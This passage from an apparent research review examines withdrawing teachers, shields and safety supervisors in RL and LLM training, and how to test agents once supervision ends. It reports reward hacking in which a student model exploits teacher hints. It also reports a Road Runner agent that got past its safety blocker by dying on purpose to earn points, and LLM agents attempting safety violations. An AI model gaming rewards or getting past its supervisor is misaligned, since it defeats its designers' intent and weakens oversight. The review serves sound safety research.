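| ATOD (preset fade) | 49.7% | 47.7% | 61.2% |
| GATS | 64.8% | 66.3% | 64.7% |

With permanent supervision, all three students finished within two points of their teacher. The largest student lost the most, scoring 21 points lower than it did when trained without a teacher. GATS students outscored both their teachers and students trained on reward alone. ATOD, an earlier method, scored lower, but it also reweights the teacher's signal within each episode, so its schedule doesn't fully explain the difference.

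A cleaner comparison used the 1.5B teacher and 7B student and varied only the schedule. Its scores are averages over one set of test tasks from each environment.

| Schedule for the teacher's weight | Average success |
|---|---|
| GATS | 69.7% |
| Straight-line fade over 20 updates | 68.3% |
| Straight-line fade over 40 updates | 59.6% |
| Straight-line fade over 60 updates | 63.3% |
| Straight-line fade over 80 updates | 63.5% |
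| Full weight for 80 updates, then none | 57.2% |

A well-chosen fixed schedule nearly matched GATS, so the main advantage of feedback may be that it avoids a search for the right fade length. The 40-update fade did worse than both shorter and longer ones, which suggests that chance affected the results. The researchers tested each trained model three times, but this doesn't capture differences between training runs.

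The sudden stop did worse than a fade over the same 80 updates, but it also gave the student about twice as much total guidance, because the weight stayed at 1 throughout. A sudden stop after 40 updates would have been a fairer test of whether gradual withdrawal itself helps.

### How early the help should end

The GATS students eventually overtook their teachers. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger teacher, a 30-billion-parameter model, to teach maths to a 7-billion-parameter student. At each point in the student's answer, training raises the probability of the token the teacher would choose next. The student therefore learns what to write, whereas a low score would only mark its own choice as poor.

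The researchers compared four schedules for the weight on this guidance. The totals below are each schedule's weight summed over training, assuming about 300 steps, as the continuous schedule's rate implies.

| Schedule | Starting weight | Weight reaches zero | Total weight | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.002 | Never | 0.6 | Good at first, then levelled off early |
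| Aggressive | 0.02 | Step 200 | 2.0 | Low early in training |
| Continuous | 0.002 | Final step | 0.3 | Lower than with the end at step 200 |
| Decay to zero at step 200 | 0.002 | Step 200 | 0.2 | Highest at the end |

The "aggressive" schedule ends at the same step as the best one, so it did worse because of how strong its guidance was, not when the guidance ended. Liu and colleagues conclude that the student needs to train on reward alone for a period before training ends. But the best schedule also gave the least help in total, which could be a simpler explanation for the result.

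On six maths benchmarks, the student averaged 45.6% with the decaying weight and 44.1% with the constant one. A similar method with no teacher reached 43.4%. Permanent help was therefore slightly better than none, whereas it was worse in all three GATS comparisons. The teacher's quality probably explains much of this difference. This teacher scored 68.6% itself, so staying close to it hardly limited the student.

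*STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) ended the help much sooner. The teacher is a copy of the student that is also given a note, hidden from the student, about the kind of reasoning a good solution needs or the kind of error in a bad one. It guides at most a quarter of the tokens in each answer, in passages selected by an annotator model. The guidance weight stays at 0.5 for 10 steps and then falls linearly to zero over the next 30. In the selected passages, guidance at first replaces learning from reward, which returns as the guidance fades. Both are at half strength at step 25, and from step 40 the student learns from reward alone.

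A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 60.2% on five benchmarks under this schedule, compared with 57.7% without a teacher and 54.9% when the guidance never ended. Wang and colleagues caution that persistent guidance may not be the only cause of the lower score, because the version with constant guidance also never restored learning from reward in the selected passages. Each score comes from a single training run.

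Withdrawing guidance at the right time did not make up for targeting it poorly. When the teacher guided every token, the student scored only 56.7%, even with a matching fade. A larger student, with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.5% with selective guidance and 78.8% without a teacher. Its gains in validation tests lasted after the guidance ended.

Robert and Qader explain that a teacher with private access to the solution can harm the student. Such a teacher doesn't need words such as "wait" and "maybe", so it gives them low scores. The student then stops using them, although it needs them to explore different approaches when it doesn't have the solution. Similarly, an agent never practises recovering from danger if its shield always acts first.

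A higher average score can hide a loss in the range of problems a model can solve. In one experiment that Robert and Qader cite, self-distillation raised the share of problems a model solved on a single try from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6% to 78.5%.

Training can also keep the teacher but gradually reduce the information it receives. ATESD, another method in the review, adjusts how much of the worked solution the teacher sees according to how quickly the student is improving. It produced gains of 0.95 to 2.33 points. The reviewers consider timing the least explored way of controlling self-distillation. They warn that some failures appear only after several hundred steps, so short experiments miss them.

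### When the student learns to rely on hints

*SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from the maths study) provides the clearest case of dependence. The student first answers a science question alone. If the answer is wrong, a teacher comments on the mistake, and the student tries again with the comment added to its text. SocraticPO has no withdrawal schedule, but the teacher responds only to wrong answers, so it helps less as the student improves.

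If an answer corrected after a hint earns full reward, the student can earn as much by failing first as by solving the problem alone. The designer meant the reward to measure reasoning, but the student can also earn it by getting good at using the teacher's hints. Liu and colleagues call this assisted reward hacking, where reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Their remedy is to penalize the student for using help.

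Under this remedy, called reward decay, an unaided correct answer earns 1. A correct answer after a hint earns only the average reward of all earlier attempts in the batch. Suppose the student solves 60 of 100 problems alone and 30 of the remaining 40 after one hint. If wrong answers earn 0, each correct answer after a hint earns 0.6. The algorithm reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average over all 140 attempts, which is about 0.56, so it reinforces unaided correct answers much more strongly than hinted ones.

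| | Full reward after a hint | Reward decay |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an unaided answer | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for an answer after a hint | 1 | 0.60 |
| Average over all attempts | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Unaided answer, relative to average | +0.36 | +0.44 |
| Answer after a hint, relative to average | +0.36 | +0.04 |

Reward decay reinforces unaided answers about ten times as strongly as assisted ones. It never penalizes a corrected answer, so the student can still learn from the hint. If the hints made all 40 retries succeed, the reward for assisted answers would equal the average, and those answers would not be reinforced.

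The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter student on chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. The table gives its average accuracy with two teachers.

| Reward for answers after a hint | 4B teacher | 27B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decay | 0.7498 | 0.7624 |
| Fixed discount (factor of 0.8) | 0.7406 | 0.7259 |
| Full reward | 0.7188 | 0.7057 |

Training without a teacher reached 0.7388, so under full reward the student did worse with either teacher than with none. The stronger teacher hurt the student more, presumably because its hints were easier to turn into correct answers. The fixed discount was too small to prevent this. In the example with 100 problems, it would leave an assisted answer 0.20 above the average, five times the gap under reward decay.

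Early in training, success after hints rose faster under full reward, so a designer who watched only assisted performance would have preferred the version that ended up worse. Much of the training under full reward may simply have gone toward answers that work only when the student can see a hint. The experiment doesn't show that the student failed its first attempts on purpose.

Giving the teacher the correct answer lowered the student's accuracy in most cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's hints then revealed too much.

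### Guardrails during training

Searches for 2026 work found no study that gradually withdraws a safety monitor or guardrail while a language model trains. The closest experiment removes a guardrail all at once. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small reasoning model with a prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They kept the prompt throughout training but removed it for the final test, because people who download an open model may not use such a prompt.

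Before this training, 15.4% of the model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe. After training with GRPO the figure was 15.2%, and after training with the researchers' method, ESPG, it was 9.9%. ESPG tries random changes to the model's weights, moves towards those that score well and limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Both methods used the same guardrail, so training with it was not enough to make the model safer once the guardrail was removed.

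Latif and colleagues note that their results don't isolate the effect of removing the prompt, because their tests with the prompt used different questions and settings. How much the model depends on its guardrail is therefore unknown. They also used the same AI model as the judge in training and in the test, and trained only once with each method.

Safe behaviour can outlast the training that produced it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. However, that experiment changed the training goal and did not withdraw a supervisor.

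## Testing the agent alone and keeping it safe afterwards

The agent may still be unsafe when the withdrawal schedule ends and the supervisor stops intervening. Testing the agent without the supervisor can reveal this. If the agent keeps learning after the test, the result can become outdated, because an agent that no longer encounters danger can forget how to avoid it.

### Why a low intervention rate is not enough

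*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as

$$\text{IR}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(\pi(x)\notin\mathcal{U}_s(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_s(x)$ is the set of actions the shield accepts in state *x*, and *d* is the distribution of states the agent visits with its shield on. Enlarging the accepted set lowers the rate even if the agent has not changed, as can happen with SRATRL's moving threshold.

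The dependence on *d* causes a different problem. Suppose a car makes trips of 1,000 steps and tries to turn the wrong way into a one-way street at step 100 of each. The supervisor corrects the turn, and the car drives the other 999 steps perfectly. The intervention rate is 0.1%, but without the supervisor the car would meet oncoming traffic on every trip. The training records also contain no data on what the car would do after entering that street.

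Counting only completed violations under supervision is even less informative. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured both attempted and completed violations by language models that could use software tools. In one condition, Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% but completed them at a rate of only 41%, because controls in the environment stopped the rest.

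### A test procedure

A test of whether withdrawal is complete can follow these steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the policy, with the same randomness in its actions that it will have in use.
2. Take control away from the supervisor, but keep its original, full-strength version running as a silent monitor that records every action it would have changed.
3. Run the copy from many independent starting states, including some close to danger, and disturb its sensors, its actions and its surroundings.
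4. Count a run as a failure if the agent breaks the safety rule or does not complete the task.
5. Put comparison agents through the same test.

Tests without the supervisor belong in simulation or in settings where errors do little harm. If even one failure is unacceptable, the designer can leave the supervisor on and use the share of episodes in which it intervenes as an upper limit on how often the agent would fail alone, as with Turchetta and colleagues' safeguards.

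The silent monitor is useful because near misses are more common than violations. But once the agent takes an action the supervisor would have stopped, it may enter states that supervision would have prevented. Ten alarms in a row may then come from one mistake, so the share of runs with at least one alarm is easier to interpret than the total number of alarms.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe a similar test for a customer who buys a policy but cannot inspect how it works. They first run the policy without noise and reject it if it fails. Otherwise, they test it under many combinations of sensor and actuator noise and certify it only for those where an upper bound on its failure rate is acceptable. They also count not completing the task as failure, because otherwise an agent that ends every episode immediately would look perfectly safe.

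Each comparison agent in the last step answers a different question.

| Comparison agent | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Never supervised | Whether supervision made the final policy safer or less safe |
| Always supervised, tested with the supervisor on | What the designer gives up by removing the supervisor |
| Always supervised, then frozen and tested alone | How dependent an agent becomes without any withdrawal |
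| Released suddenly, then trained further | Whether withdrawing the supervisor gradually helped |

Without a comparison to agents trained with no supervisor, two methods would have looked better than they were. Könighofer and colleagues' snakes, trained with a shield and tested without it, did worse than snakes that never had one. Turchetta and colleagues' lunar landers failed slightly more often than landers trained without a supervisor. This comparison is easy to leave out because training without a supervisor seems unsafe.

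### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, its chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the first two results in the table below, and the others follow from the same formula.

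| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

When there are *k* failures, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the *p* that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05 .$$

They chose it because simpler approximations are unreliable when failures are rare. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. With one failure, it takes 473 runs in total to bring the bound back to 1%.

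The bound applies to each run, so the number of failures per hour depends on how long a run lasts. If each run lasts ten minutes, a failure rate of 1% per run means about six failures in 100 hours of use.

These formulas also assume that the runs are independent. If neither the agent nor the simulator is random, 300 runs from three starting positions provide no more information than three runs. GS and colleagues therefore reset the simulator and draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode. *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share equipment or an operator.

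Repeating the test until the agent passes also makes the result less reliable. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs. If a team tests 20 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The team should choose a version first and then test it on new runs. Testing one policy under many conditions raises the same problem. Showing with 95% overall confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% under each of 25 combinations of noise takes 619 clean runs per combination instead of 300.

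Comparing two agents usually takes more runs than testing one. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs per agent, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By a similar calculation, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 runs per agent.

### An audit of 75 policies without their filter

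Gadipudi and colleagues' November 2026 study of robot teams comes close to this procedure. They trained the teams under a central filter, removed it and audited 75 of the resulting policies. Each policy ran for 100 episodes per test setting without random exploration. At every step, the researchers used the filter's conditions to measure, without intervening, how much faster the policy used up its safety margin than the filter would have allowed.

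They also calculated this excess on a fixed set of test states, of which 40% were artificial near-collisions, 30% came from training and 30% were training states with random changes. The table gives some of the results for robots whose velocity the policy sets directly. The excess is a root-mean-square average in metres per second. The results for CBF-RL and soft actor-critic come from one training run each.

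| Policy | Robots / obstacles | Excess in test states | Excess when running alone | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, local sensing | 5 / 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| Their method, full view | 5 / 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.3% |
| Their method, local sensing, larger team | 16 / 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16.3% |
| CBF-RL | 3 / 4 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 22.0% |
| Soft actor-critic | 3 / 4 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 100% |

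CBF-RL had the lowest average excess when running alone, yet it collided in 22% of episodes. A few bad actions in a row can cause a collision but hardly change an average over thousands of steps. The problem showed up in artificial near-collisions, where CBF-RL's excess was 16 times that of the safest policy. But these test states did not predict the extra collisions in a larger team. The policy's score on them was the same for 5 robots and 16, and the extra collisions appeared only when 16 robots ran together. Testing therefore requires both deliberately dangerous states and full runs under the conditions of use.

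In the main result, policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. Pooled, these episodes give an upper bound of about 0.17% on the collision rate, but they cover six settings with three training runs each. Each policy completed only 100 episodes, so the upper bound on its own collision rate is about 3%.

Gadipudi and colleagues also tested some policies during training, running 50 episodes without the filter every 10,000 steps. Early on, these policies collided in almost every unfiltered episode, although they never collided while training with the filter. The unfiltered collision rate fell below 20% within 50,000 to 80,000 steps and stayed near 5% for the last 100,000 steps.

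In the final test, real drones flew without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow gap and their policy steered them into each other. One failure in 18 flights is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 24%, but this is only a rough guide because the flights used several policies and layouts.

The audit did not include an agent trained without a filter, and each policy's filter was removed in a single step. The audit is a good example of how to measure the safety of a finished policy, but it provides no evidence on whether removing the filter gradually would have worked better.

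### The Pong agent that kept returning to danger

Testing a frozen policy gives little evidence about how an agent will behave while it is still learning. In an early experiment reported in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) removed an agent's human supervision and let the agent keep learning.

One study used three Atari games and treated one outcome in each as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

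The researchers then trained a neural network, the "blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. It replaced the person while the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001.

Another group of agents began under the same human supervision. Afterwards, nothing blocked their actions, but they still received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong, this penalty exceeded the best possible return from an episode by 46 points, so entering the forbidden area could never be worthwhile. The Pong agent learned to avoid the area most of the time, but its catastrophe rate settled at a low, nonzero level.

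To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted the catastrophes attempted by a Pong agent that still had its blocker. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose its actions with some randomness. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
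| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The learning agent attempted more catastrophes when its random choices were removed, about one every 13 episodes, so randomness did not explain the attempts. Switching off learning reduced them, with or without random choices. The researchers concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on other data.

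They also tracked the probability that an agent that had mastered Pong would choose a catastrophic action, and it kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3. Freezing an agent may therefore preserve it at a moment when that probability is high. A designer has to test the exact copy that will go into use, not an earlier or later version from the same training run.

The released agents in the other two games also continued to cause catastrophes, but the researchers looked for forgetting only in Pong. They removed human blocking abruptly, so the experiment does not show how an agent would behave after a gradual withdrawal. But forgetting depends on what the agent experiences after release, so a slower release would not by itself prevent it.

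### How a safe agent forgets danger

In the cliff example, one fall set Q(off) to −100, and later safe steps could not change that value. With a neural network, learning from safe steps can change it, because the network uses the same adjustable weights for many situations.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain how this leads to repeated failures. As an agent becomes safer, dangerous states make up less and less of its training data. Suppose it has 100 dangerous experiences in its first 10,000 steps and none after that. They make up 1% of its data at first, but only 0.001% after 10 million steps. If the agent then learns from random batches of 32 experiences, only about one batch in 3,000 contains a dangerous one. Many algorithms also discard old data, so the dangerous experiences eventually disappear.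 The policy can then drift back towards the danger until the agent fails and learns to avoid it again.

They demonstrated this with a simple game in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network, soon learned to turn back in time. With further training, it started moving uphill from every position and fell. Higher positions always earn more in the safe part of the hill, and a network rarely trained on positions near the edge can extend that pattern past the edge.

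A frozen agent cannot forget in this way, but its surroundings can change. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* therefore rechecks the shielded agent after every change to the system. An agent that keeps learning needs regular tests even if nothing around it changes.

A new task can make forgetting worse. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. They then repeated the sequence. With CPO, a standard safe-learning algorithm, safety costs jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button. They jumped again at the same change in the second round, although the arm had already practised pressing the button and the rule about the mug had never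 changed. These agents were trained without a supervisor, so the result is about forgetting in general, not about withdrawing a supervisor.

### Keeping examples of danger

One remedy is to store dangerous experiences and keep training on them, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lipton and colleagues tried showing a DQN its past catastrophes more often, and it did no better than an ordinary DQN. When Coursey and colleagues mixed old experiences into the training of a simulated running robot, its final reward was about a quarter of what ordinary training achieved. The robot had few safety violations, largely because it ran too slowly to break the speed limit. On the two other benchmarks, the stored data did not fit in the computer's memory.

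Zhang and colleagues also keep old unsafe and borderline experiences, but only to train their permanent filter and its supporting networks, so the task policy does not have to retain information about danger.

Lipton and colleagues had more success with a separate "fear model", which predicts the probability *F*(*s*) that a catastrophe will follow state *s* within a fixed number of steps. The states just before each catastrophe go into a permanent store. Half the fear model's training examples come from this store and half from safe states, so it continues to see danger however rarely the agent fails. Its prediction lowers the target for the agent's Q-value:

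$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the fear. On the hill, with λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. The method also worked much better than an ordinary DQN at balancing a pole on a cart, but only if the model predicted danger far enough ahead. With just five steps of warning, the agent could no longer prevent the fall, so the researchers extended the range to 20 steps.

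Results on Atari games were less consistent. In Asteroids, the fear model increased reward and reduced deaths. In Seaquest, it increased reward but left the death rate about the same, possibly because the extra points outweighed the added risk of dying.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the fear penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε = 1%, this bound is 0.005 for λ = 0.5 but 0.4 for λ = 40, which is too loose to be reassuring.

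The fear model needs past catastrophes to learn from, and a well-protected agent has none. A designer could instead use the states just before each intervention, which the supervisor's records already contain, but Lipton and colleagues did not test this. Gadipudi and colleagues used artificial near-collisions, which could also serve as examples, but did not test whether these prevent forgetting over a long period of further learning.

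### Protecting what the network has learned

Coursey and colleagues tried to preserve the agent's knowledge directly with Safe EWC, which combines elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with a penalty for safety costs in the reward. EWC estimates how important each network weight was for earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones. The table compares Safe EWC with CPO, using average reward for the first two tasks and success rate for the third.

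| Task | CPO: cost | Safe EWC: cost | CPO: performance | Safe EWC: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, with damage and repairs | 496 | 393 | 1,536 | 1,631 |
| Four-legged robot, with damage and repairs | 886 | 312 | 2,709 | 2,690 |
| Robot arm near a mug | 68,818 | 25,014 | 85% | 14% |

For the walking robots, Safe EWC lowered costs without a clear loss of reward, although the costs for the running robot varied widely between training runs. The arm avoided the jump in costs when its task changed, but it seldom completed a task. EWC without the cost penalty had costs close to those of ordinary PPO for the running robot and higher for the other two, because it preserves whatever behavior earned reward before, whether or not it was safe.

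### A list of fatal actions

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a method that stores dangerous actions outside the agent's neural network. Whenever the agent takes a catastrophic action, the method adds the state and action to a list and prevents the agent from choosing that action in that state again. The agent therefore cannot repeat the mistake, even if its network forgets it.

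They tested this in a gridworld where lava occasionally covered some squares. Only their agent always learned the best route. It also never repeated a mistake, whereas every other agent repeated one within 200 episodes. Two cautious agents made fewer mistakes in total but hardly moved. When ten agents shared one list, they learned the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate lists.

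The gridworld suited a list because the researchers designed it so that the agent could learn nothing about lava on one square from experience with lava on another. The method also requires a limited number of separate states and a reliable way to identify the action that caused each catastrophe. If a car skids on ice, the cause may have been its speed ten seconds earlier. A list also does not prevent a mistake the first time, unless the designer fills it from the supervisor's records.

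A list of forbidden actions is a small shield, so an agent that uses one is not fully independent. But looking up an action takes much less computation than running a full safety filter, and the list can be stored on the agent. The list may be enough when the original supervisor was too slow or available only in the laboratory.

### Refresher supervision and restoring support

The designer can also bring the supervisor back from time to time. Saunders and colleagues suggest several periods of human supervision, mainly to give the blocker new examples as the agent's behaviour changes, but they did not test the idea.

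Human refreshers could take a very long time, because a safe agent seldom does anything that needs correcting. In Pong, a person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and the blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. At first, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and collecting as many examples would have taken about 110 days. Starting refresher episodes close to danger would shorten this, and using an automatic supervisor would require much less human time.

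A silent monitor can show when to restore the supervisor. If the original supervisor would have intervened in 1% of episodes in the final test, the designer could restore it whenever at least five of the next 100 episodes trigger alarms. If the agent has not changed, this happens by chance in only about 0.3% of 100-episode blocks. If the alarm rate has risen to 10%, the rule detects the change about 98% of the time. The designer should restore the supervisor immediately after an actual violation. The monitor's threshold must stay fixed, because one that loosens as alarms become rarer would have the same weakness as SRATRL's.

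This requires a monitor that works wherever the agent does. Gadipudi and colleagues' full filter needs information from every robot, but each robot can calculate its own share of the excess from what it senses locally. The researchers plan to use these measurements during operation to decide where the policy needs more training.

If an agent must continue to learn, the designer can keep a tested, frozen version in control, train a copy separately, and switch to the copy only after it passes the same tests. Shperberg and colleagues similarly propose checking every new policy against the list of known catastrophic actions before deployment.

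The designer also has to retest the supervisor before relying on it. In Road Runner, an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early version of Saunders and colleagues' blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The blocker did not recognize the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's training data, and retraining it on the corrected data reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.
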